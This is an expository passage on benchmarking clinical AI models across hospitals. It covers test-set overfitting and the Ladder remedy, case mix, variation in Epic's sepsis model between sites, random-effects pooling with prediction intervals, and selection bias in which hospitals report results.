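MedHELM calculates how large a difference each of its benchmarks can reliably detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × σ / √n, where n is the number of cases and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference between two models' scores. For two models from the example, σ is 0.57, so a test on 200 patients can reliably detect only differences of 11 percentage points or more. With 1,000 patients, this falls to 5 points.

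A hospital should state how many models it tested and retest the best one on patients whose records weren't used to choose it. If new patients are scarce, it can choose the model on half of its cases and report the score on the other half, though this widens the confidence interval.

#### How repeated submissions wear out a private test set

Keeping the test cases private stops developers from training on them, which is one reason MedHELM includes private datasets. But every published score reveals a little about the cases. A model owner who adjusts a model, resubmits it and keeps only the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the model to those patients.

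An owner could exploit this without seeing any patient records. Suppose it submits 100 models that each guess "sepsis" or "no sepsis" for every patient in a fixed but arbitrary way. On 200 patients, some models get slightly more than half right and others slightly less. The owner reverses the guesses of every model that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined model will be right for roughly 71% of these patients, but only about 50% of any others.

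The simplest remedy is to limit each owner to one or two submissions per release. Rounding the scores also helps because it hides small gains.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder method as another remedy in 2015. The leaderboard changes an owner's score only when a new submission beats that owner's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. With a margin of 0.05 and a previous best of 0.80, a submission that scores 0.83 leaves the leaderboard at 0.80, and one that scores 0.86 moves it to 0.85. The owner learns nothing from the many small changes that an attack like the one above depends on. But the method also hides small real improvements and any drop in score. A committee could use it while owners are still developing their models, then publish a full report on the version each owner enters as final.

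Fresh cases are the most reliable remedy, and hospitals admit new patients every day. If the committee replaces the test set each year, anything an owner has learned about last year's patients soon stops being useful. However, each new set needs new labels, and scores from different years come from different patients. Running the reference model on every new set helps show whether the cases have become harder.

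### Why a score expires

Hartwell's report describes how one version of a model performed on patients admitted in 2025. The report becomes less useful as the model and the hospital change. The owner may update the model, or the laboratory may give lactate a new code, which stops the results from reaching the model without anyone seeing an error. Doctors may also start ordering tests earlier or treating a different mix of patients.

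A useful model can lower its own later scores. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before organs fail, the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, and the alert counts as false. A falling positive predictive value could therefore mean that the model is getting worse or that staff are using it well.

In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace the usual external validation, in which researchers test a model once on data from elsewhere. A good result elsewhere shows only that the model worked there at that time, so a hospital should test the model on its own patients before use and keep testing it.

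A large organisation can afford the computing. Bedi and colleagues estimate that one full update of MedHELM's leaderboard, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, costs at most $11,739, so four updates a year would cost about $47,000. Labelling is the larger burden. Checking 400 charts, as Hartwell did, takes 100 hours of doctors' time, although the hospital can reuse the labels for every sepsis model it wants to test.

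Many hospitals are not equipped to test AI on their own records. Pennic (2026) writes in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93% of health systems in an industry survey use AI, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. If regulators or vendors came to rely on local testing, the poorest hospitals could be the least protected.

Quarterly testing also has statistical drawbacks. Hartwell has 240 sepsis cases a year, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points. A quarterly test would have only 60 cases and a margin of about 12 points, so it could easily miss a fall from 63% to 55%. It would also produce false alarms, because a hospital that checked 10 metrics every quarter against 95% limits would expect about two warnings a year even if nothing had changed.

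These objections are good reasons to test less often and more selectively, but old scores still go out of date. They are also a reason to keep external validation, since a small hospital may never have enough patients to detect a problem that a larger one could find. A sensible schedule would be a full test once a year and another whenever the model or the record system changes substantially.

Between tests, the hospital can track figures that need no new labels, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert and the share with no lactate result. In imaging, Assess-AI offers near-continuous monitoring, and the American College of Radiology provides a tool for investigating locally where the AI and the radiologist disagree. Hartwell could also print an expiry date on its report, either the end of 2026 or the day it installs a new version of the model, whichever comes first.

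## Comparing and combining scores from different hospitals

Once several hospitals have published reports like Hartwell's, readers will start to rank them. But a model can get different scores at two hospitals even if it is equally good at both. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays is right on 95% of simple cases and 70% of complex ones, wherever it runs. At a community hospital where 80% of the cases are simple, it scores 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70%, or 90%. At a referral hospital where 30% are simple, it scores 77.5%.

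The whole gap comes from case mix, the make-up of each hospital's patients. If both hospitals also report their scores on simple and complex cases separately, anyone can calculate that each would have scored 82.5% with an even mix of the two.

Positive predictive value can vary far more between hospitals because it depends on how common the condition is. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 67% at a hospital where 20% of patients have the condition, but 14% at one where 2% do.

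### The AUROC depends on the patients too

The AUROC depends on how much patients differ from one another, but it does not change just because a condition is rarer. In this invented example, a model sorts patients at two hospitals into three levels of risk, and its predictions are perfectly calibrated at both.

| Predicted risk | Hospital A: patients (of whom cases) | Hospital B: patients (of whom cases) |
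|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 (2) | 50 (1) |
| 10% | 100 (10) | 200 (20) |
| 40% | 100 (40) | 50 (20) |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The model's predictions are just as accurate at Hospital B, but the patients there are harder to tell apart because more of them are in the middle group, and the model cannot rank patients within a group.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 models of heart disease risk. The models' median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new data from clinical trials, which often admit only a narrow range of patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from testing on more uniform groups of patients.

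It is hard to predict which hospitals will score higher. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at the cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres. But for sepsis, hospitals with more cases have tended to score lower.

Case mix also varies between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services in one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap could be due to differences in patient numbers, since weak associations are easier to detect in larger groups. But simple scoring rules also did worse in the services where their variables were less informative. Two hospitals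 with the same overall sepsis rate could therefore get different scores because one has a larger intensive care unit.

### Equipment, habits and treatment

Some differences between hospitals have nothing to do with how ill the patients are. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures, and another hospital might use its scanners differently.

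Documentation habits also matter when comparing scores. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded hormone treatment came from differences between the clinicians who examined them. Some asked about it more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormone treatment. The University of Michigan notes that US federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, which could also influence how staff record sepsis.

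More careful measurement may lower a model's score. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that a model's performance could change substantially when a hospital measured the inputs differently from the setting where researchers had tested the model. A model trained on rough blood pressure readings may do worse on precise ones, because it has learned how much weight to give a rough reading.

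Hospitals that follow the same written definition can still label cases differently, which can shift their scores. Seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A hospital's score would therefore depend partly on which radiologist labelled its X-rays.

Treatment can prevent the event that the model predicted. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 100 patients will develop sepsis unless treated early, and the model raises 300 alerts, 60 of them for these patients. At the first hospital, staff ignore the alerts and all 100 develop sepsis, so the sensitivity is 60% and the positive predictive value is 20%. At the second, doctors act on the alerts and prevent sepsis in 20 of the 60 flagged patients. The records then show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 50% and its positive predictive value 13%,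 although patients there benefited from the alerts.

*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) calls such treatment an interfering event and advises researchers to report how they handled it. A hospital that has not yet deployed a model can avoid the problem by running it without showing staff the alerts. If staff already see the alerts, the hospital should at least say so in its report.

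### One sepsis model in nine hospitals

The clearest example of how much scores can vary is Epic's original sepsis model. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured its performance at nine hospitals in one US network. They used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

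The table gives each hospital's result, which the researchers supplied to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
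| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

With so many patients, chance cannot explain a range from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

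That explanation is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to establish it. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC in the table is about −0.8 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but only about −0.2 without Hospitals A and B. The pattern depends largely on those two hospitals, which may share some other feature that lowers the score. Hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have more patients with cancer and multiple illnesses, so the data cannot show which of these matters most.

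### The new version in four health systems

These figures still matter because more than 100 organisations were using the original model as recently as August 2025. Some hospitals have switched to the second version, but the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found large differences between hospitals for that version too. The last row of the table is a new calculation from their published figures. It estimates the positive predictive value each health system would have had if 4% of its patients had developed sepsis.

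| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis | 0.7 days | 1.0 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
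| The same, at a 4% sepsis rate | 13% | 18% | 28% | 36% |

Oregon has the highest published positive predictive value, and MetroHealth has the third highest. When the values are adjusted to a common sepsis rate, MetroHealth's is the highest by a wide margin. The published value is useful to doctors at MetroHealth because it reflects the alerts they receive, four in five of which are false, but comparing the model's performance across sites requires the adjusted value.

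Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is often more complex. The two health systems with the lower AUROCs contributed data only from large referral hospitals. Differences in length of stay may also have affected the scores. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. Most of them were probably easy to rank as low risk, like the emergency visits that raised the AUROC at Mass General Brigham.

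The four systems also tested slightly different versions of the model, because each had adjusted it to its own past patients. Their data covered different periods, with two months in late summer from Emory and more than a year from MetroHealth. A benchmark committee could prevent both differences by fixing the model version and the dates.

### Making scores comparable

Several methods can reduce the effect of such differences. Each relies on an assumption that can fail, so a committee should use more than one.

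#### Comparing models within each hospital

If two models run on the same patients at the same hospital, the case mix, equipment and labels are the same for both. The committee can calculate the difference between their scores at each site and then combine the differences. The table shows an invented example with five sites.

| Site | New model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
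| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The new model's AUROC varies by 0.16 between sites, but its lead over the reference model varies by only 0.02. The lead averages 0.05 (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.06). Readers can therefore be fairly sure that the new model is better, but they cannot tell what AUROC it will have at their own hospital.

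By the same reasoning, Wong and colleagues' most reliable finding is that the second version of Epic's model beat the first at all four health systems. But the sites had adjusted the new version to their own patients, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the adjustment. Staff also saw only the new version's alerts, which could have influenced the labels in its favour.

*Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared models within each hospital to find out whether hospitals should train their own to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. A locally trained model was not the best option at any of the 23 hospitals in the comparison, and five hospitals had too few cases to train one. Checking each hospital was important because an overall average could have hidden a few large hospitals where the local model was best.

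This method assumes that the difference between two models is roughly the same at every hospital, which may not be true if one of the models was developed at a participating hospital. Burkhart and colleagues compared two kinds of model at three health systems. One was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict the next event in a patient's record, and the other used a standard method based on decision trees. The transformer led by 0.017 in average AUROC when they tested the models at the health system where they had trained them, and by 0.070 when they tested them at a different one. The committee should therefore ask model owners where their training data came from, and publish the difference at each site along with the average.

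#### Running a reference model everywhere

Sometimes each hospital tests only the model it already uses. Suppose Hospital P reports an AUROC of 0.84 for one product and Hospital Q reports 0.80 for another. Both also run the same reference model, which scores 0.78 at P and 0.70 at Q. P's product is then ahead of the reference by 0.06 and Q's by 0.10, so Q's product may be better despite its lower score.

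This assumes that the same patients are difficult cases for the reference model and the other models. A reference that relies heavily on lactate will do poorly at a hospital that seldom measures it, and any product that doesn't need lactate will then seem impressive. The committee could reduce this risk by using two reference models with different inputs. It should also stop sites from adjusting the reference to their own patients, because an adjusted reference would no longer be the same at every site.

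The reference score has its own margin of error, which makes the comparison less certain. If each of the four AUROCs has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, the gap of 0.04 between the two leads has a standard error of 0.04, which is too large to choose a product on. In practice the error would be somewhat smaller, because both models at a hospital run on the same patients.

#### Standardising the case mix

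The X-ray example at the start of this section used standardisation. Each site reports its score for every group of patients, and the committee weights those scores using the same mix of groups for all sites. This works well for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC is harder to standardise because it also depends on comparisons between patients in different groups.

The committee has to choose the mix of simple and complex cases. An even split is convenient but may not describe any real hospital. Alpers and Westphal recommend stating in advance which patients and setting a score is meant to represent. When they read 90 studies from 2021 that appeared to test a model on outside data, only 50 specifically described what kind of change in setting they were testing.

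El-Hay and Yanover's *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* describes a related method that lets one hospital estimate how a model would perform at another without receiving any of its records. The second hospital shares only a summary table, which might list the average age and the share of patients with each illness. The first hospital weights its own patients so that their weighted averages match the table, then recalculates the model's score with those weights.

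Suppose the first hospital has 800 simple cases and 200 complex ones, and 30% of the second hospital's cases are simple. Each simple case gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375, and each complex case gets 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5. If the model is right on 95% of simple cases and 70% of complex ones, the weighted accuracy is 77.5%, which is what the second hospital would find. But most of the result depends on 200 patients, and the weighted sample is about as informative as 390 ordinary patients. The method would not work if the first hospital had no complex cases.

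*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) tests its method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, then on real data. The method uses a table of summary statistics about a hospital's patients to predict, with little effort, whether a model is worth testing there. It cannot replace the test, because it assumes that the model does equally well on similar patients everywhere and that the table includes every characteristic that matters. For example, a table of ages and diagnoses cannot correct for a different scanner or for doctors who record less in their notes.

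The adjustment for sepsis rates in the earlier table similarly assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same if the rate changed. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that this is doubtful because places where an outcome is more common often have different kinds of patients. If MetroHealth had twice as much sepsis, its patients would probably also be sicker, so its adjusted figure of 36% may be too high.

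Standardisation also needs scores for small groups, which sites may have to withhold under disclosure control. A committee would do better to choose three or four broad groups that every site can report than twenty that most sites have to withhold.

#### Reporting calibration separately

A model can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still be badly wrong about their risk at both. Suppose it predicts an average risk of 8% at each, but 4% of patients develop the condition at one and 16% at the other. The AUROC could be 0.80 at both, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases, which Hartwell also reported, would be 0.5 at the first and 2 at the second. Such ratios are usually averaged on a logarithmic scale, which here gives 1, the value for perfect calibration. The committee should therefore publish the ratio for each site.

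*Validation of prediction models* studied patients in hospital with heart failure and found that the effect of each risk factor varied little between hospitals, while the underlying risk varied substantially. In such cases, a hospital may be able to correct a model by raising or lowering all its predicted risks instead of training a new one. The AUROC would not show the need for this correction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of deaths after heart surgery whose AUROC showed no steady decline in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, but by the end of that period its average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died.

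Calibration can also look good overall but be poor at individual hospitals. Cao and colleagues found that their multi-hospital models were generally well calibrated across all patients, but they did not check calibration hospital by hospital.

Comparing calibration assumes that every site counts the outcome the same way. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical patients, one counted 330 cases of sepsis and the other, which used billing codes, counted 137. A model that predicted 330 cases would look perfectly calibrated at the first hospital, but at the second it would seem to predict 2.4 times as many cases as there were.

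### Combining scores from several hospitals

A simple average treats each hospital's score as equally reliable, which can be a mistake. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Model Predicting Bipolar Transition in Patients With Depression*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran the same five models at each of several South Korean hospitals and averaged the results. At one hospital, only 30 patients later developed bipolar disorder. The researchers set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, so the AUROC there would have depended on about six cases.

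The usual solution is to give more weight to more precise scores. Each site then has to send a standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved its score. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* had to estimate all six standard errors it needed because none of the original studies had reported them. A benchmark can avoid this by including the calculation in its scoring code. The code can use bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the site's own patients, with replacement, and records how much the score varies between them. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* uses bootstrapping both for this and to measure how strongly errors in different scores are related, so that researchers can pool the AUROC and calibration together.

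#### Random-effects pooling

The simplest way to pool scores assumes that the model has one true AUROC and that hospitals' scores differ only by chance. This method gives the new model an average of 0.79 across the five sites above, where each score has a standard error of 0.02, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.81. That interval is far too narrow. Three of the five scores are well outside it, and chance cannot explain a range from 0.70 to 0.86.

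Random-effects pooling assumes instead that each hospital has its own true AUROC, and it estimates how much these vary.

1. The average of the five scores is 0.794.
2. The variance of the scores is 0.00418. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004. The remaining 0.00378 is the estimated variance between hospitals, equal to a standard deviation of about 0.06.
3. The standard error of the average is √(0.00418 / 5), or 0.029.
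4. With only five sites, the variance is itself uncertain. The calculation allows for this by using the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.776. The 95% confidence interval is 0.794 ± 2.776 × 0.029, or about 0.71 to 0.87.

This interval describes the average across hospitals. A hospital considering buying the model needs a prediction interval, which estimates the score the model would get there. It adds the variance between hospitals to the uncertainty in the average, giving √(0.00378 + 0.029²) = 0.068, and multiplying by 2.776 gives a margin of 0.189. The 95% prediction interval is about 0.61 to 0.98, so the model could be mediocre or nearly perfect at a sixth hospital.

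Adding more sites narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval, because the prediction interval also reflects real differences between hospitals, which more data cannot reduce. With 100 sites and the same variation between them, the confidence interval would be about 0.78 to 0.81, but the prediction interval would still be about 0.67 to 0.92.

Random-effects pooling gives the most weight to the hospitals with the smallest standard errors, but the weights become more equal when scores vary a lot between hospitals. The choice of weights can change the result. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, the average AUROC across the nine hospitals is 0.65 if each counts equally and 0.63 if each is weighted by its number of encounters, because the largest hospital had the lowest score.

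#### Using the logit scale

The upper end of the prediction interval, 0.98, is suspiciously high for a model that never scored above 0.86. If the average had been 0.85 with the same spread, the interval would have reached 1.04, above the maximum possible score of 1.

Statisticians avoid this by converting each AUROC to a logit, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), which has no upper or lower limit. They calculate the interval on that scale and convert it back. For the five sites, this gives an average of 0.80 and a prediction interval from about 0.56 to 0.92. The interval now extends further below the average than above it, which makes sense because a good model has more room to get worse than to improve.

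The same calculation for the 11 results in the meta-analysis of Epic's original model gives a prediction interval of about 0.50 to 0.78, so the model might have been no better than chance at a new hospital. A reader could easily have mistaken the published confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, for the range to expect there. The prediction interval is itself rough, because nine of the results came from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan.

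A prediction interval for calibration can be even wider. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of Covid-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the model's AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths. A new hospital might therefore see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many.

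A prediction interval is reliable only for a new hospital that resembles those already tested. If all the tested hospitals were large teaching hospitals, the interval may not apply to a small rural one. Hospitals that did not take part may also differ in other ways.

Many papers instead report I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. It is about 90% for the five sites and was 99.7% for Epic's original model. A high I² does not necessarily mean that hospitals differ a lot. If the five sites had tested enough patients to reduce their standard errors to 0.005, I² would have risen to 99% with the same scores. The prediction interval is more useful because it is in the same units as the score.

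### Averaging hospitals or pooling patients

The average of several hospitals' AUROCs can be very different from the AUROC of all their patients pooled together. The pooled AUROC also depends on how patients at one hospital rank against patients at another, a comparison that doctors don't need when deciding whom to see first on a ward.

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.70 at each of two hospitals. Hospital R has 100 patients with sepsis and 400 without, and Hospital S has 20 with sepsis and 980 without. The model predicts a higher risk for every patient at R than for any patient at S, perhaps because R's patients are older.

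| Pairs of patients | Number of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both at R | 40,000 | 28,000 |
| Both at S | 19,600 | 13,720 |
| Sepsis at R, no sepsis at S | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Sepsis at S, no sepsis at R | 8,000 | 0 |
| All pairs | 165,600 | 139,720 |

The AUROC for all patients is 139,720 / 165,600, or 0.84. The model seems much better than it is at either hospital because it gave patients at R the higher risk, and sepsis is more common there. If it had instead given every patient at S the higher risk, for instance because S recorded a blood test in different units, the combined AUROC would have been 0.30.

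Some privacy methods add up counts from all sites and then draw a single ROC curve, which gives a combined AUROC. A committee that uses one of these methods should say so, and should also publish the average of the separate AUROCs if the sites can release them. The combined AUROC is the right choice for a question that spans hospitals, such as which patients in a region should get a scarce treatment.

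### Whether one number is enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so a test shows only how a model did in one place during one period. They say the common practice of declaring a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8 has no scientific basis. Even good results from dozens of varied hospitals would not guarantee that the model would work at another.

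Epic's original sepsis model scored 0.72 at Hospital C and 0.54 at Hospital A. Testing it at only one of them would have produced a score that was correct for that hospital but wrong for the other.

But hospitals and regulators still have to make decisions. A hospital may have a dozen products to choose from and enough staff to test two. A regulator has to make one decision about whether a company may sell a model to thousands of hospitals. If researchers refuse to give them a summary, they will probably rely on the vendor's, and Epic's figures for its original model were higher than nearly all those that outside researchers found.

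A summary score can also mislead if it combines results that should be kept separate. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* pooled one model from each study and found an average AUROC of 0.794. The researchers warn against treating this as a precise or general measure of performance. It averages different models as well as different hospitals, so a buyer can't use it to judge how well any particular product works.

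The best compromise is to report the range of results along with the average. For the five sites, the committee could report an average AUROC of 0.80, a prediction interval from 0.56 to 0.92, and a lead of 0.04 to 0.06 over the reference model. It could also report the chance that the model would score below a preset minimum at a new hospital, which is about one in eight for a minimum of 0.70. A regulator could then decide how much risk of poor performance to accept and require buyers to test the model locally before using it.

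The committee also needs to publish each site's sepsis rate, hospital type and patient mix next to its score, as far as disclosure control allows, so that hospitals can find the sites most like themselves. A hospital where 12% of patients develop sepsis would have learned more about Epic's original model from the AUROCs at Hospitals A and B (0.54 and 0.56) than from the average of 0.65.

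## Which hospitals and results are missing

A small rural hospital may find no similar hospitals in a benchmark's results. Scores go missing for several reasons, each needing a different remedy. The table shows where hospitals, patients and scores can drop out of the sepsis benchmark.

| Filter | What decides it | Example of what drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to take part | Staff, computers, money and patient numbers | A 20-bed hospital with nobody to prepare the records |
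| Willingness to take part | The hospital's managers | A hospital that expects a poor score |
| Entry to the test set | The protocol and the hospital's records | A patient with no recorded arrival time |
| Release of the result | The hospital, and sometimes the model owner | A low score for a product the hospital has just bought |

Each filter can cause selection bias, an error that arises when the reported sites, patients or results differ systematically from the rest. Even if every published score is correct, the average of those scores can differ from the average across all hospitals.

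### Which hospitals test AI at all

The main national survey of US hospitals asks about local testing but not about shared benchmarks. A hospital that never tests AI on its own records is unlikely to join a benchmark.

The American Hospital Association added questions on predictive models to its technology survey in 2023, and Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the answers in *Health Affairs*. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic records. Of these, 61% tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data (about 40% of all hospitals) and 44% tested them for bias (about 29% of all hospitals). Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a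 multi-hospital system.

Nong's team suggested several reasons why a hospital might not test its AI models. Some hospitals may lack the money or technical skills, which outside help could provide. Others may underestimate the harm a model can do, see no financial reward in testing, or believe that nobody requires it. Free software would do little to persuade these hospitals to test.

ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had tested it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures are much higher than the earlier 61% and 44%, but they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, while the earlier figures seem to cover only those that had tested all or most. On the stricter measure, ONC's figures rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias.

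The next table uses the stricter measure for 2024. The last column is the product of the first two and estimates the share of all hospitals of each type that use predictive AI and test most of it for accuracy. Critical access hospitals are small, remote hospitals, generally with no more than 25 beds.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of these, test most models for accuracy | Use it and test most of it |
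|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 15% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 65% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 30% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Uses another vendor | 50% | 52% | 26% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in systems grew within a year. Among hospitals in systems that used predictive AI, the share testing most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share among independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%.

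The survey may overstate how much testing happens at individual hospitals in a system. Its question covers evaluations on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can answer yes because a large one in the same system tested the models. The large hospital's results may be a poor guide to how the models perform at the small one. For example, Epic's original sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals in a single network.

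The survey is also incomplete, since only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that hospitals that did not respond were more likely to be small, rural and independent. Researchers give extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this corrects only for characteristics they can measure.

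Even among hospitals that responded, many did little testing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals checked their models for accuracy, checked them for bias and monitored them after installation. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 47% did all three for most of their models and 33% did none.

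A 2026 industry survey found that fewer than half of health systems had a dedicated environment for testing AI. This is weaker evidence because UPMC, the Pittsburgh health system that produced the survey with the firm KLAS Research, has an interest in the result. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations evaluate outside AI products before using them, but it also promotes Ahavi, UPMC's platform for testing AI.

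The sample is also small. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 11 of 25 respondents (44%) had a testing environment, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 63%. Pennic gives the sample as 27 health systems, perhaps because only the 25 that had deployed outside AI answered the questions about testing it. "Evaluation" ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. Some leaders said they could not easily use their own data to test AI built into a vendor's platform, a problem that more staff or computers might not solve.

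Language models are now reaching hospitals that have had little experience with other AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but the study found no clear difference for generative AI.

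### Where the data come from

Research on medical AI draws most of its patients from richer countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* examined 164 studies that reported where their patients lived. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries supplied none. China and the United States together supplied almost half.

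The pattern holds for commercial products and public test files. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* counted 192 datasets used to validate AI for eye images. A quarter (48) came from low- and middle-income countries, but 42 of those were from China and India. According to *State of abdominal CT datasets*, about 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe.

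There are gaps within rich countries too. In 2020, Stanford HAI described a review of US studies that had trained diagnostic AI. Among the studies where researchers could identify the patients' location, 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no data. These figures are old and concern training data, but a benchmark built through the same university hospitals could easily repeat the pattern. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural projects often lacked equipment, staff, funding and patients. These projects most often tested a model on a randomly held-back part of the same dataset used to build it, which can make the model look better than it is.

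Running a benchmark locally can help include more hospitals, because they can take part without releasing records. In the brain-tumour competition, the organisers already held scans from 8 institutions, and Zenk and colleagues added 24 more that kept their own scans. This brought in three more continents and more than quadrupled the number of test cases. The number of cases still varied widely between sites and regions, and the researchers called for more cases from the places with the fewest.

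### How volunteers distort an average

Suppose 100 hospitals could run the sepsis model. Its AUROC averages 0.85 at 40 well-resourced hospitals and 0.75 at the other 60. The average across all 100 is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.79.

Half of the well-resourced hospitals report a score, but only 5% of the others do. If the hospitals that report are typical of their group, the published average is (20 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.75) / 23, or 0.84. Inviting more hospitals would not correct this average. At the same response rates, 1,000 hospitals would still give 0.84, and the narrower confidence interval would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

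Readers of the benchmark see 23 scores, which add up to 19.25, and know nothing about the other 77 hospitals. They can still calculate how far the average of those 23 scores could be from the average for all 100 hospitals. If all 77 had scored 0.5, the average for the 100 hospitals would be (19.25 + 77 × 0.5) / 100, or about 0.58. If all 77 had scored 1, it would be (19.25 + 77) / 100, or about 0.96.

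These worst-case bounds assume only how low or high the missing scores could be, not why the hospitals didn't report them. The bounds are too wide to help anyone choose a model, but they show that a claim of 0.84 for all 100 hospitals depends mostly on assuming that the hospitals that didn't report scores resemble those that did. A prediction interval calculated from the 23 reported scores depends on the same assumption.

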